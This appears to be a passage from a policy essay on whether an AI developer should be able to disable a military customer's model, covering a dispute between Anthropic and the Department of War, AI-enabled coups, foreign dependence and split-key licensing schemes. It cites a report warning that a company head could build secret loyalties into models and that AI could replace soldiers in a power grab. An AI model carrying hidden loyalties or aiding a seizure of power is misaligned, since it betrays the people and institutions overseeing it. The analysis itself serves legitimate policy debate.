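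The developer may also restrict the wrong uses. Irpan thinks AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he allows a possible exception for shooting down a missile when no person could react in time. Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) describes a brief, filed in support of neither side, that argues Anthropic's ban overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems. If a model recommends targets and an exhausted officer approves each one in a few seconds, the model's mistakes may kill the same people they would in a fully autonomous weapon.

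### Unlawful orders and seizures of power

A more serious argument for withdrawal concerns leaders who use a model against their own citizens or to stay in power:

1. Leaders who abuse power need many people to cooperate, and some of those people may refuse or warn the public.
2. AI could do much of their work.
3. Courts and legislatures may respond too late.
4. The developer should therefore be able to stop the model.

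In an essay that month, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies. As a practical example, Irpan writes that the US government already holds a great deal of information about each citizen. The work of combining that information now limits surveillance, but AI could make that work easy.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, made a broader version of the argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and the researchers warned that AI systems could replace many of those soldiers and officials.

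The danger exists even if everyone obeys the law. According to Irpan, a leaked Anthropic memo said that the negotiations failed over a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covers information from data brokers. If buying and analysing such data is legal, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it. Microsoft told the California court that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control, and described this position as consistent with the law. Anthropic's bans barely restrict the Department where the law already forbids these things. Where the law allows them, the bans protect people, but the Department is right that a company is restricting its lawful operations.

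The argument is weakest in its last step. Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts, so it might learn of an attempted coup from the news. By then the plotters might control the machines, and they could cut any connection to the company or threaten to arrest its staff. Even if the off switch worked, it might also disable the model for units resisting the coup.

An off switch would also give the company power it could abuse. Davidson and his colleagues warned that the head of an AI company might seize power, for example by building secret loyalties into its models. An executive who could disable an army's systems could threaten to do so during a disputed election.

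Trained refusals are better suited to this danger because they don't depend on anyone outside noticing an abuse, such as election rigging, and acting on it. But a government that can read the weights could train the refusals away, and Claude's refusals were among the D.C. Circuit's reasons for upholding the model's exclusion. The developer can probably best prevent abuse before delivery, while it can still decide whom to supply.

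### Declining to take part

Anthropic also refused the Department's terms on moral grounds. Amodei wrote that it could not "in good conscience" accept them, and the company told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Companies often turn down customers, and Thayer accepts that they may turn down the government. The Defense Production Act may limit that freedom in an emergency, but the government then has to use a power that Congress gave it.

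A developer's right to refuse to supply a model doesn't justify disabling a system that people already rely on, just as a surgeon's right to refuse to operate doesn't justify leaving halfway through an operation. A developer that objects to how an army uses its model can stop providing new versions and technical help. That ends most of its involvement without endangering soldiers who had no part in the disagreement.

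Many of Anthropic's supporters defended this right to decline and objected mainly to the penalty. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns that technology companies will reconsider selling to the government if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply chain risk. According to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026), former service secretaries called it dangerous to designate an American company for reasons other than national security. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

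The penalty could make the Department's problem worse. A company that risks exclusion by openly asking for limits may instead sign a contract it dislikes and object only after the model is in use. The Department would be better off hearing those objections before it buys.

### When another country controls the off switch

A foreign government that buys an American model could lose access through a decision by either the company or the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that allies can lose a model "overnight" if the United States wishes. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so a company's promise never to cut off a customer would give a foreign ministry little protection.

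AFPI's argument about accountability counts against American control when the buyer is a foreign government. British voters cannot remove Amodei or the US commerce secretary. If decisions about force belong to officials who answer to a country's own voters, a British ministry should want a model that the US government cannot stop.

The United States has its own reasons for wanting some control, since a friendly government might fall or pass the model to an enemy. The US faces the same problem when it sells weapons, and normally handles it through legal conditions on their use and transfer. In 2025, when some Europeans feared that Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them, the US office in charge of the aircraft said the jets had no kill switch. The buyers still depend on the United States for software and spare parts, so Washington could gradually weaken their fleets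 by withholding these. The Department of War depended on Anthropic for new versions of Claude in much the same way.

Foreign governments have also had little influence over American decisions about access. European leaders met President Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that June but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme that lets the US government examine certain models before anyone else. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so allies can't tell in advance which models the scheme covers.

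Some governments are looking for alternatives. RUSI describes a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, which includes a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI capacity. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Other countries are turning to open-weight models, such as Singapore, whose national programme builds on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to make countries in the Global South more reluctant to rely on closed models.

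RUSI doubts that these projects will bring full independence. A British model may still need American chips. Singapore can keep running the version of Qwen it has downloaded, but it depends on Alibaba for the next version unless it can develop the model further itself. A country considering an open model also has to weigh any loss of performance against the risk of losing access to a better model.

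A legal promise from an American supplier gives a government some protection, but little in an emergency. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud operations. A judge might block such an order, but Anthropic had to act on the June order the day it arrived. A ministry with its own copy of the model and a licence that didn't expire could keep working while the case was in court, provided that Washington had let the company export the weights.

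### Who else could hold the switch?

The simplest compromise is to let the customer hold the off switch. The US government does this with nuclear weapons, which have electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. The government, not the manufacturers, controls the codes. With a customer-held switch, the Department could act on a developer's warning without giving the developer any power over its operations. But the switch would be useless against leaders who were abusing the model, since those leaders would control the switch.

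Several parties could share control instead. Suppose a model runs on an expiring licence, and each renewal needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* key holders. The number of holders who must refuse in order to stop the model is

n − k + 1

Sharing also changes the risk of an accidental stop. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a renewal is due, and these chances are independent, the results are:

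| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the model | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% |

Requiring every holder to sign each renewal is the worst choice for an armed force, because each holder gets a veto and about one renewal in seven fails by accident. If two signatures out of three are enough, the developer can't stop the model alone and accidental failures are rare. If the other two holders are the Department and a judge, the judge effectively decides every dispute between the Department and the developer.

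The judge would need a security clearance, protection from dismissal and enough information to understand the dispute. Such an arrangement is possible, since the US already has a court that reviews secret applications for surveillance. However, that court usually hears only from the government, and a developer without access to the logs might have little to tell the judge.

The accident figures also hold only if the holders lose contact independently, but an enemy that jams a ship's communications cuts it off from all of them at once. Split keys are therefore a poor choice for air defence or a ship at sea. They make more sense for a system that searches records about a country's own citizens, where a few days' interruption usually does less harm and the danger of political abuse is greater.

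A foreign buyer could use the same method to resist outside pressure. A ministry could hold one key, give another to a trusted ally and leave the third with the American developer. If the US government ordered the developer not to sign, the ministry and its ally could keep the model running. However, the US government might forbid the developer to sell on those terms.

Independent inspectors could supervise the customer without being able to interrupt its work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors can't shut down a reactor, but they can report that a country has broken its commitments. Inspectors with access to a model's logs could report abuses in a similar way, and would be best at detecting those that continue for months, such as a surveillance programme. They would need a legal right to see the logs and someone outside the chain of command to report to. They could also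 tell the developer that the customer had broken the contract, without revealing the operation involved.

The developer could then use its right to stop supplying new versions. This seems the easiest to defend of the powers a developer might keep over a military model. It lets the developer end its involvement, leaves the installed model running and requires no shutdown mechanism that an enemy could seize. A transition period in the contract would give the customer time to find a replacement.

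The right to stop new versions does little to prevent a government from abusing the copy it has already installed. A government that needs the model for only one campaign against its opponents can ignore the threat of losing the next version. The developer has to consider that possibility before it delivers the weights, and perhaps should not deliver them to some governments.
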